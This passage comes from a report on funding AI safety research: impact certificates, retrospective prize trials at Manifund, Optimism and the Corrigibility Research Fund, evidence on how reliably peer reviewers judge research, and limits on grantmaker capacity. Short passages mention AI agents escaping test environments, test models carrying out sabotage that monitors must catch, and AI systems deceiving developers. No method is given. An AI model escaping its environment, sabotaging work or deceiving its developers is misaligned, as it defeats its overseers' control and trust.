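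| Investor's return elsewhere | Share needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| 25% a year | 63% | 98% | More than the whole claim |

An investor who knows the field can do better. If she believes the chance is really 40%, half the claim is worth $80,000 to her, a return of about 17% a year over three years. Supporters of certificates hope that people with good judgement will make money this way and do much of the grantmakers' work. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes a version from the original proposal in which the body that pays the rewards could create a "project token" for each project.

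### Two small trials in AI safety

In 2023 Manifund let entrants to the AI Worldviews Contest sell shares in their possible winnings. The contest had announced its prizes beforehand, so selling shares mainly protected writers against getting nothing for a good essay. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. In Manifund's example, an author with a 5% chance of winning each prize has expected winnings of $5,625.

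Manifund suggested that authors start by selling 10–20%, which would bring this one about $1,100 at most. It also offered $50 for 5% of every good-faith entry, valuing each essay at $1,000. Such sums are welcome to someone who has already written the essay but too small to pay for weeks of writing. Authors could also list an essay before writing it and use the offers to decide whether it was worth writing, which is much closer to the purpose of certificates. Manifund does not seem to have published what the investors earned or whether anyone wrote an essay because of an offer.

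The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for research on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it and stay in charge. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute runs the fund as a volunteer. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in prizes for work done during 2026, including the months before the fund existed. According to Manifund, the fund paid $27,000 in July and $48,000 at the end of September, and hoped to pay over $60,000 more in December.

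Researchers don't have to apply for the prizes. Harms looks for good work on forums and paper archives and invites suggestions. The same work can win more than once, possibly in later years, so an idea that looks better over time can earn more. In a comment on the announcement, he mentioned that he had given prize money to a critic of corrigibility, which suggests that researchers don't have to share his opinions to win. It is too early to know whether the prizes have drawn anyone into the subject.

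The fund also makes ordinary grants. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and eight got a total of $132,000. One grant went to a group led by Rubi Hudson, whose paper on corrigibility Harms was embarrassed to have missed when it came out the year before. He now finds it very impressive. If a specialist can overlook such a paper in a field this small, judges who cover all of AI safety will overlook many. Letting work win in later years gives judges another chance to find it.

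### What Optimism's rounds showed about voting

Optimism ran by far the largest trial, rewarding software and other work that had helped its network or Ethereum. It gave selected community members one equal vote each. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first four rounds paid out over $100 million in Optimism's own tokens.

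| Round | Projects paid | Voters | How votes became money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 22 | In proportion to the square roots of the votes |
| 2 | 195 | No reliable figure | The average vote |
| 3 | 501 | 145 | The median vote, for projects with at least 17 votes |
| 4 | 230 | 108 | Votes on 16 measures of impact, with a ceiling per project |

Optimism's first round, in 2021, was worth $1 million. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Buterin (2021) compared the winners with those of Gitcoin, an Ethereum platform where a crowd of small donors directs the money. He thought Optimism's winners were somewhat better, though he called this highly subjective. He also couldn't tell whether hindsight had helped or whether 22 experts choose better than a crowd.

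Voters couldn't judge some projects even in hindsight. To assess Ethereum.cn, which translates technical articles into Chinese, a voter would have to read Chinese and know the Chinese Ethereum community. Buterin reckons that practically none of the 22 voters did. The major winners were all technology projects, and they were better known than Gitcoin's winners. Buterin considers their prominence an intended result, since projects that have already been useful tend to be well known. But a voter who recognises a project's name may not know whether it is useful or only famous.

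The voters also spread the money surprisingly evenly, and the top project got only three times as much as the one in 25th place. Buterin blamed the formula, which added up the square roots of a project's votes and paid in proportion to the total. The usual version squares that total first, so a project with three times the total gets nine times the money.

More voters and more money did not solve these problems. The median voter in the third round spent 16 hours reviewing, which would have allowed about 90 seconds for each of the 643 applicants. Voters instead chose which applications to review, and *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports that some picked projects they already knew and liked. Unknown projects then struggled to reach the required 17 votes, and worried applicants sent voters private messages. In a small, unrepresentative poll, voters had received more than 15 messages each.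 One participant said the round felt "a bit like a popularity contest". An applicant in the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread* complained that teams with no experience of lobbying were at a disadvantage.

That round's awards were hard to defend as a measure of usefulness. A project in the top 1% got about 300,000 tokens, compared with 45,000 for the median project. The biggest award, 660,000 tokens, went to a group of over 100 full-time contributors, or about 6,000 per contributor, while the 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of 15,000. Among applications running on Optimism's own network, the top 20% by fee revenue generated for the network got only 5% of the rewards.

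For the fourth round, Optimism stopped asking voters to judge projects one by one. Open Source Observer, which analyses data on open-source software, says it scored every project on 16 measures, such as how many new users it had attracted, and voters decided which measures mattered. This saved voters a lot of work. But *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* argues that the method introduced selection bias, and that even in hindsight it is hard to tell how much good a project did or what caused it. Such measures would be a bigger problem in AI safety, because citations and downloads are much easier to count than prevented accidents.

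Better voting rules can deal with part of the problem. Suppose five voters give a project 10, 10, 12, 14 and 50 tokens, and the 50 comes from a friend of the team. The average is 19.2, and the friend can raise it to 29.2 by voting 100, but the median stays at 12. However, the projects' medians won't add up to the budget, so Optimism had to scale them, and the friend could then help the team by giving its rivals fewer tokens. Briman and colleagues find that voters could gain by misreporting their views under all four of Optimism's rules. They recommend adding artificial ballots and adjusting them until the medians fit the budget exactly. Under that rule, voting honestly is always the best choice for a voter who only wants the result to be close to their own views. The rule would stop some cheating, but it wouldn't help voters judge whether a site such as Ethereum.cn is good.

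Optimism has since paused the programme. It wrote in its 2026 *Guide to Season 9* that letting the community allocate money "no longer aligns with our current business or governance strategy". A comment on its *Season 9 Final Report* mentions a 12-month pause. Briman and colleagues had put the money reserved for future rounds at $1.3 billion. The stated reason was strategy rather than bad results, but the organisers had also struggled to measure whether the rewards worked. The reason makes little difference to anyone who spent 2025 working on free software in the hope of a reward. A donor who wants researchers to rely on a distant prize has to commit the money so that the donor can't take it back, as the vaccine donors did with the World Bank.

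### A hundred awards with hindsight

A reader of *AI safety prizes* suggested a much longer commitment, the rolling hindsight prize, which would reward work done in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one jury a year for the next ten years. Each jury would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year it was judging, or split the money between several projects. The 100 awards would total $1 billion and run from 2028 to 2046, with a peak of $100 million in 2037.

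Repeated awards would let later juries correct earlier ones. A fashionable result from 2027 might win in 2028 and look worthless by 2032, while a neglected paper could win several later awards. Nobody would have to decide now how much hindsight is enough. The proposer admits that the scheme depends entirely on who sits on the juries and whether they explain what they consider a good outcome. Well-known jurors with published opinions would help researchers guess what might be rewarded, though researchers might then write to please them.

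For a typical safety nonprofit, the incentive is weaker than one might expect from $1 billion. Suppose a small team thinks it has a 1% chance at each of the ten awards for its year. Its expected winnings are $1 million, but they are worth only about $614,000 today if the team discounts future money at 10% a year. Smaller awards for more projects would suit such teams better. A commenter on *AI safety prizes* prefers a yearly "Nobel prize for AI safety", where a trusted panel honours the best technical, policy and fieldbuilding work and prestige matters more than money. That would cost far less, but it wouldn't cover researchers' living expenses.

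### Investing first and paying later

If the donor's investments earned 10% a year, about $378 million set aside in 2026 would pay for all 100 awards. Delaney's estimate that paying later could more than double what the money buys relies on the same growth, but whoever funds the work in the meantime also wants a return.

The two effects are easy to combine. To get $1 of work done today, a donor must promise an average of (1 + *r*)ᵗ dollars in *t* years, where *r* is the yearly return that whoever pays for the work requires. If the donor's own money grows at *g* a year, each dollar set aside buys

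((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))ᵗ

times as much research as a dollar of grants. When the two rates are equal, the answer is 1 and the donor gains nothing. With 25% for the donor, 10% for the researchers' backers and a three-year wait, it is about 1.47. At those rates the multiplier reaches 2 only after about five and a half years.

Those rates are too favourable to the donor, because backers who could buy AI shares themselves will want at least the same return. A researcher who lives on savings or borrows on a credit card needs an even higher one. If she needs 30% and the donor earns 15%, a three-year delay in payment makes the research cost the donor 44% more than a grant would. The donor also has no guarantee of earning 25%.

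Donors who can't yet sell their shares have a better reason to pay later, because a promise lets them support research they can't fund today. Delaney also points out that by the time the awards are due, advanced AI systems may be able to help judge the work, which would save experts' time. But both advantages depend on announcing the prize now, because a donor who quietly invests for five years and then rewards the best work leaves researchers without support in the meantime.

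### Paying people before the verdict

The most practical objection is that researchers need salaries while they work. One start-up in Optimism's feedback thread had got most of its money from ordinary grants elsewhere and asked for more support between rounds. Optimism's winners also had to wait for their money after the results, and one complained of a month's delay followed by a 90-day lock on the tokens. Harms suggests starting a project with a grant and supporting it with prizes once it has proved good. That is probably the best arrangement for small teams, though someone still has to decide which projects get grants.

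Judges can also consider need. Buterin imagines a young developer who could take a secure job on a $100,000 salary or work independently for the public good. Independent work gives her a 30% chance of succeeding some other way and a 50% chance of a retrospective reward. If judges ignore need and the two chances are unrelated, she has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If they reserve rewards for people without other success, that chance falls to 20%, which could easily persuade her to work independently.

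An investor who owns small shares of many projects doesn't care which ones need money. Favouring need also gives teams a reason to hide their other income, and judges must spend time checking that income. Buterin would give need a little weight but judge projects mainly on their effects. Where certificates work well, judges can ignore need because the team has already been paid.

### Famous work and lucky gambles

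Optimism's experience suggests that, even with hindsight, judges will favour projects they have heard of. Buterin proposed that specialists could vote only within their own categories, or share written reasons with the other voters. He also suggested putting a project to the full vote only after, say, three voters had approved it, so that the others would have fewer to read. He wanted secret ballots too, because voters may hesitate to mark down a friend's project in public. Changing the voting rules won't help a project that nobody has read, so in AI safety it would also help to pay some judges to look for good work by unknown people.

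Lucky gambles are harder to deal with. Suppose a team wants to publish a way for AI agents to escape from test environments, to help defenders. Publishing it has an 80% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 20% chance of helping attackers do $10 million of damage, so on average the world loses $1.2 million. But if judges pay $1 million when the project turns out well and nothing when it doesn't, the team will receive $800,000 on average. Its investors have the same incentive, because they can lose only what they paid.

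To remove that incentive, judges must deduct the harm that a successful project risked. Here the deduction is (0.2 / 0.8) × $10 million, or $2.5 million, which wipes out the reward. But to calculate it, judges have to estimate the odds before the result was known, which is the kind of forecast that retrospective prizes were supposed to avoid. Refusing to reward certain kinds of work is simpler. For example, Harms won't fund research that he expects to speed up AI capabilities noticeably, even if it also makes progress on corrigibility. For less clear cases, a fund could offer confidential advance rulings, so that a team whose work is ineligible finds out before publishing it.

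### Late prizes and short timelines

Many AI safety researchers think AI may transform the economy, or cause a catastrophe, within a few years. A prize due in 2037 is worth little to someone who expects money will no longer matter by then. If the small team with a 1% chance at each of the ten rolling awards thinks there is a 20% chance each year that any prizes still to come will become worthless, the value of its chances falls from $614,000 to about $256,000.

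The team could sell its claim to an investor who expects slower progress and would still value it at close to $614,000. A price of $400,000 would satisfy both sides. But the investor must be confident that the fund will last until 2037, and few funds can promise that. Harms warns that even his fund may not continue beyond this year.

Paying sooner is more reliable. If the funder shared the same $100 million equally among the first three juries, the team's chances would be worth about $547,000, more than double, but no jury would have more than three years of hindsight. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays much sooner still, awarding prizes every few months. A judge who rewards a summer paper in September can see whether the argument is sound, but can't yet know whether any AI company will use it.

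## How well judges can tell useful research from the rest

Every way of funding research depends on someone recognising useful work, whether from a proposal, a finished paper or its effects years later. There is almost no data on how well people do this in AI safety, but there is a lot from medicine and machine learning. This is because funders and conferences in those fields ask experts to score thousands of proposals and papers, and researchers can compare the scores with what happened next.

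### Scores on proposals and what came of them

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, ranks each proposal against others read by the same panel and gives it a percentile score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Two economists counted the papers, citations and patents that came from each of 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same panel and year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and university. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

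Allowing for applicants' past publications reduced the gap in citations only from 20% to 15%, so the reviewers noticed something in the proposals that the publication lists didn't show. But the economists studied only proposals that won money, because a grant helps a researcher to publish, so they couldn't say how the rejected ones would have turned out. They also couldn't tell whether the panels were recognising important research or popular topics, since both attract citations.

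In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant with above-median citations and one without, choosing the one with the better score would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

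The two results describe effects of about the same size, though they sound contradictory. In the economists' data, before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations. The average grant had 291 citations, so the gap is about 54, which is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of 574 citations across grants. The share of variation that a score explains is the square of that fraction, or about 0.9%. Better scores therefore go with better results on average, as the economists found, but a panel mostly can't use them to tell which of two strong proposals to fund, which is the question Fang and colleagues studied. Leaving out the worst-scoring grants also makes any score look less informative.

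Suppose a funder has 100 strong proposals and money for 50. Based on Fang and colleagues' figures, choosing by score would fund 29 of the 50 proposals that end up in the top half for citations, while a lottery would fund 25. Four more good projects may justify a quick review, but they are too small a gain for months of expert time.

Reviewers may also undervalue new ideas. In a randomised experiment at a leading medical research university, 142 faculty members evaluated 150 proposals. Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked about 4.5 percentile points lower, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The penalty is modest, but it matters more in a field such as alignment, which has few established methods.

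### How far reviewers agree

If two experts reach unrelated verdicts on the same proposal, at least one of them is not detecting its quality. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using a copy of the NIH's procedure. They found no agreement on quality in either the ratings or the written comments, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Critics reply that all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually. Reviewers may still be able to reject a bad proposal even if they can't rank strong ones.

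*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with a somewhat wider range of proposals. In it, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed at the first attempt. With the NIH's usual three reviewers per proposal, the overall score had a reliability of 0.2, meaning that about 20% of the variation in scores reflected differences between proposals.

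Averaging more opinions helps, though slowly. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2 when *r*, the correlation between any two reviewers' scores, is about 0.077. With the same *r*, it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. It takes 36 to reach 0.75, the usual standard for "good" reliability, and no AI safety funder has that many qualified people to read each proposal.

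Reviewers agreed most about the applicant's record and least about the significance of the research. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged the record by counting publications and past grants. Different reviewers would get nearly the same count, so their ratings would be consistent but might have little to do with the quality of the project. Grantmakers in AI safety often say that they give more weight to the applicant than to the plan. They may well agree with one another about applicants, but that would be weak evidence that they are right.

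Discussion can also create false comfort. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another of a view that other panels didn't share. Judges in the S-process revise their curves as they talk, so they may lose some of the independence that justifies having a dozen of them. A simple precaution is to record each judge's opinion before the first meeting.

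Reviewers are more reliable when the proposals differ more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers who were consistently out of line with their colleagues accounted for only 3% of the disagreement, so a funder would gain little by replacing or retraining these reviewers. Most of the disagreement came from particular applications or from variation the data didn't explain. Specialists chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

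Reviewers also agree more about poor proposals than about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time when it was poor and 33–35% of the time when it was among the best. Some of that gap would arise by chance, because two reviewers who both give the same verdict often will often agree. But it fits the NIH data, in which reviewers are much better at screening out weak proposals than at ranking the rest.

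### Two committees and the same papers

Reviewers often disagree about finished research, even though it should be easier to judge than a proposal because the results are available. NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is by secretly sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*) and on 203 of 882, or 23%, in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

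The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, which is a lot given that each accepted only about 22.7%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected half. Two committees accepting 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, so the real committees made about a third fewer inconsistent decisions than chance would.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

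| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers chosen for talks) | 88.8% | 8% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| 22.7% (the actual decisions) | 50.6% | 35% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on three. Committees choose talks partly for their broad appeal, so the first row exaggerates how much they disagree about quality. The result should still concern AI safety funders, whose rounds are very selective. The UK's Alignment Project and grantmaking.ai both funded fewer than one application in ten. If their judges are no more consistent than those at NeurIPS, a second set of judges would have picked mostly different applications.

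Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because many papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection as agreement, inconsistent decisions fell to 16%. Authors can't rank their own work much better either. Researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better about a third of the time.

Reviewers can also be consistent without being right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations (a correlation of 0.05, about the size of its margin of error). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22.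 One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers could recognise weak papers, but above a certain standard their scores didn't predict influence. Their confidence was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.25 among the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel confident when a paper is clear, and that clear papers also attract more readers.

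These experiments weaken one argument for retrospective prizes, because the NeurIPS reviewers were judging finished work and still disagreed about half of the winners. Hindsight therefore helps mainly by showing judges what happened after publication, such as failed replications and unexpected uses. The experiments also support having several funders. Cortes and Lawrence prefer inconsistent errors to consistent ones, because a good but unfashionable paper can then still be accepted somewhere.

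### Long grants, small grants and lotteries

How a funder pays may matter as much as whom it picks. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds people for years at a time and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on shorter NIH grants for specific projects. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they took bigger risks.

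This is good evidence that the package works, but weaker evidence that longer deadlines in particular help. The institute chose its scientists and may have seen promise that didn't show up in the economists' data. It also gave them generous funding and prestige, and nobody can separate the effects of those from the effect of the longer deadlines. For AI safety, the result supports multi-year grants to people with strong records, which Coefficient Giving already makes. It is less useful for deciding which newcomers to fund, since they have no record to judge.

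Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants to small firms is more convincing about cause. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded them from the top until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike, so she could attribute later differences between them to the grant. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. A second grant of about $1 million had no such effect. A small early grant can therefore help a start-up raise venture capital, perhaps by paying for a prototype. But Howell measured investors' interest, which doesn't apply to a safety nonprofit because it has no investors.

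A lottery gives an even cleaner comparison, because chance alone decides who gets the money. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of proposals and choose among them at random. *Research Funding* argues more fully for this modified lottery, on the grounds that peer review has failed to set priorities among good proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, and the British Academy has drawn lots among good applications for its small grants since 2022.

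Lotteries save time in the final choice and stop reviewers from favouring people they know. They show whether the grants did any good only if the funder follows the applicants who lost as carefully as those who won. Research on grant review in general has neglected such comparisons. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, which found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review".

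### Money and attention in AI safety

Nobody has run studies like these on AI safety research. The closest is an analysis of the field's history that covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and compares funding with scientific attention for each research direction. It measures funding by itemised grants and attention by the number of preprints matching a keyword search. It then divides each direction's paper count by the number expected if its funding had produced papers at the field's average rate.

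Interpretability has the most papers relative to its funding, about 37 times as many as expected from its $1.04 million in grants. Governance, agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) have fewer papers than expected from their funding. A donor might conclude that interpretability is good value, or that it is badly underfunded.

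Neither conclusion is safe, because interpretability must have cost far more than $1.04 million. The count leaves out the salaries that AI companies pay many of the people who write these papers. It also leaves out investment, including $50 million for the interpretability start-up Goodfire. In addition, $83.6 million of the grants had no specific direction. If interpretability received 5% of that money, its total would be five times as large and the ratio would fall from 37 to about 7.

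The paper counts are just as unreliable. Removing the word "interpretability" from the search cut that research direction's count severalfold, because the word matched general machine-learning papers. Governance researchers mostly write memos and draft laws, so counting preprints makes their funding look wasted. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because every company that sells a chatbot adopted it. That is a success of a kind, but most of those papers would have been written even if no safety donor had known about the method.

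When a research direction's funding is far out of proportion to its number of papers, a funder can ask who is paying for the work and whether they will continue. The comparison doesn't show which direction should get the next dollar, because that depends on what another dollar would add, not on what past dollars produced.

Published reviews of past AI safety grants are even rarer. Funders such as Coefficient Giving have listed their successes, but a proper review would cover every grant from a given year, including the failures.

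### Citations, adoption and expert ratings

Funders can't directly observe whether research has made an AI catastrophe less likely, so every practical measure of its success is a substitute. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a research programme cuts that to 0.9%. Detecting the difference by counting catastrophes would require watching two otherwise identical worlds for about 150,000 years each.

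Citations are easy to count and hard to dispute, but they measure other researchers' interest rather than usefulness. A paper that shows how to break a popular safety method may get hundreds of citations without making any model safer. Citation counts also miss unpublished work, such as a private warning that persuades one company to drop a dangerous training method.

Adoption by AI companies is closer to the goal, but it is hard to measure, as forecasts by the company FutureSearch show. FutureSearch predicts what individual AI safety projects will achieve with different amounts of funding. It counts Transluce, which makes tools for examining the behaviour of AI systems, as successful if two organisations name the tools in official evaluation documents. Many organisations already use the tools privately, but that doesn't count. The AI Futures Project gets credit only for work released after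 1 August 2026, which excludes its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. For AI Safety Camp, which runs projects for newcomers, someone outside the project must build on the work, and hiring the person who did it is not enough.

Strict rules like these stop a forecaster from counting a friendly mention as success. But companies and governments rarely credit outside work by name, and FutureSearch lowered many of its forecasts for that reason. The measure therefore favours groups whose work officials like to cite. It can also count adoption that did little good, or even did harm. If a company uses a nonprofit's monitoring tool but would have built an equally good one a month later, the nonprofit only made the tool available a month sooner. The tool may also have done harm if it made the company confident enough to release a riskier model.

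FutureSearch's best idea is to forecast each project's chance of success with and without the money. If a project has a 20% chance without a grant and 26% with it, the grant adds six percentage points, however impressive the project is. FutureSearch judged that a further grant would add much less to a group whose researchers had just joined Resolution, the large new alignment organisation, because they already had plenty of money. It also warned that the largest possible grant to one theorist might discourage other donors. Grantmakers should ask these questions, but each project either gets the money or doesn't, so nobody can check both forecasts.

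Expert ratings can account for private influence, work that somebody would have done anyway, and harm, which citation counts don't measure. But they have all the problems of the NIH panels, and a new one because raters know which projects became famous. In AI safety, many experts also disagree about what the danger is. Someone who expects AI systems to deceive their developers will rate a lie detector highly, while someone more worried about terrorists using chatbots may see little use in it, so the average of their scores would reflect neither view.

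Technical tests avoid some of this. A funder can measure whether a new monitor catches more sabotage by a test model than the old one did. The improvement is real and repeatable, but it reduces risk only if dangerous models behave like the test model and companies install the monitor. It makes sense for funders to use several measures and to be suspicious of a project that does well on only one.

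### A lottery among borderline proposals

A funder could learn a great deal by drawing lots among borderline proposals. Judges would first sort proposals into clear acceptances, clear rejections and a borderline group. Three to five years after the draw, independent experts would rate the borderline applicants' work without knowing who had won. They should rate everything each applicant had done since the draw, because people who lose a grant often do something else that is useful.

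Because the draw would pick winners at random, any difference beyond chance between the average ratings of winners and losers would be due to the funding. The funder could also test its judges by recording their scores before the draw and checking whether the winners they had scored higher did better. To find out whether judges wrongly screen people out, it could include in the draw a few applications they had clearly rejected, but no dangerous ones.

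The number of applicants needed depends on how much difference a grant makes and how reliable the ratings are. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / (*d*² × *ρ*)

applicants, where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations and *ρ* is the reliability of the ratings. An effect of 0.3 means that a random winner would have done better work than a random loser about 58% of the time.

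| True effect of the grant | Perfect ratings | Reliability 0.5 (12 raters) | Reliability 0.2 (three raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 per group | 126 per group | 314 per group |
| 0.3 | 175 per group | 350 per group | 870 per group |
| 0.2 | 390 per group | 785 per group | 1,960 per group |

The reliability figures come from Forscher and colleagues' study of NIH proposals, and raters with several years of hindsight may be more reliable. If they aren't, a reasonable target is 350 winning applicants and 350 losing ones. At grantmaking.ai's average grant of about $30,000, the winners would receive $10.6 million, which the funder would have given to somebody anyway. If 12 raters each spent two hours on every applicant at $75 an hour, the ratings would cost another $1.3 million.

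No single funding round is big enough to measure a grant's effect by lottery. If grantmaking.ai had drawn lots for its 33 grants among the 91 projects its reviewers endorsed, a comparison with 12 raters per project could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.86 standard deviations or more, which would be astonishing for a $30,000 grant. To detect smaller effects, several funders would have to pool their borderline cases for a few years and use the same rating form.

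Pooling would also help with a second problem, that losing applicants find money elsewhere. If 40% of them get an equivalent grant from another funder, a true effect of 0.5 would appear to be 0.3, and the sample needed would rise from 126 to 350 per group. Funders that shared their records would at least know who had received which grants, though they could not fairly forbid one another to fund the losing applicants.

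Averages may also be the wrong measure, since donors often hope that a few outstanding projects will justify all the rest. The funder could instead ask raters to pick out the outstanding projects. Detecting a rise in their share from 5% to 10% would take about 430 applicants per group, so the experiment would be only slightly larger. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take more than 2,000 per group. The funder would learn almost nothing about its next hundred grants from a single breakthrough, even one that transformed the field.

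Most funding rounds already turn away projects that reviewers consider worth funding, and the evidence from the NIH and NeurIPS suggests that luck plays a large part in deciding which. Even so, some grantmakers will dislike leaving good projects to chance. No AI safety funder appears to have tried such a test, though BlueDot makes enough grants to run one alone. Its much larger career grants would be a better place to start than its rapid grants, which may be too small to have a detectable effect.

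## Whether grantmakers, ideas or researchers limit what money can do

Even a funder that could reliably recognise the best projects would need staff to find them, founders to start them and researchers to do the work. If any of these is scarce, doubling the money may buy much less than double the research. People at the large funders mostly think that grantmakers are the scarcest. Hazell (2026) argued this in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, a few weeks after leaving Coefficient Giving. He had regularly seen Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund because nobody had time to examine them properly. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving called staff time "the main thing" that stopped it from increasing its impact. It had already closed a call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders.

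These people have seen the problem first-hand, but many were also recruiting. Mendel and Muehlhauser, for example, made their arguments in job advertisements. Coefficient also says it will keep refusing some good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. So when a good project goes unfunded, the reason isn't always that the funder has too few staff.

### How much money each grantmaker moves

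Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Others have repeated the figure widely, usually without the footnote where he calls it a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. He gets 70 to 90 if he includes programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. A summer 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin lists 109 AI safety staff at eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient. The money per person depends heavily on which headcount is used.

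| People counted | Share of 2025's $570m | Share of 2026's $1.85bn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $19m | $62m |
| 60 | $9.5m | $31m |
| 109 | $5m | $17m |

The commonly quoted figure of about $10 million a year each fits 60 grantmakers and the money of 2025.

The figure of $47 million for each of Coefficient's three technical investigators in 2025 is rough, because it combines a forecast of the whole year's grants with a count of staff on one day late in the year, both from Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. The team tripled in size that year. If it grew steadily from one investigator to three, the average was two, and each handled $70 million. Under either estimate, a few people handled a lot of money, but that doesn't show that they ran out of time for good proposals.

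Mendel has better evidence for a shortage of grantmakers. His team's grants roughly tripled along with its staff, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If good projects had been rare, the new staff should have found worse ones. However, the team was judging its own work, and it might have found plenty to fund because the field was growing quickly anyway.

Grantmakers can also give more money without doing proportionately more work, because a $20 million grant doesn't take ten times as long to investigate as a $2 million one. Manifund found 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, which averaged about $1.8 million. Even if only 30 of Coefficient's 70 staff investigate grants, each would handle seven or eight a year, plus the proposals they reject. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 was larger than Mendel's forecast for his whole team's 2025 giving.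 Staff time limits how many new projects a funder can examine much more than how much money it can give.

This helps with a puzzle Scott Alexander raised in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses temporary judges to move millions to well-regarded groups. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser replied that headhunting founders takes far longer than answering applications, and that his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and headhunting.

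Coefficient's hiring standards limit how quickly it can add staff. When it offered Mendel his job, it had no other candidate left. His team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather stay in research. The team was willing to lower its standard slightly but feared long-term harm if it went further. Muehlhauser's team takes recent graduates, but only as many as its experienced managers can supervise. The staff shortage is partly a result of Coefficient's choice to maintain quality, and a bigger salary budget won't fix it quickly.

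### Founders, researchers and computing

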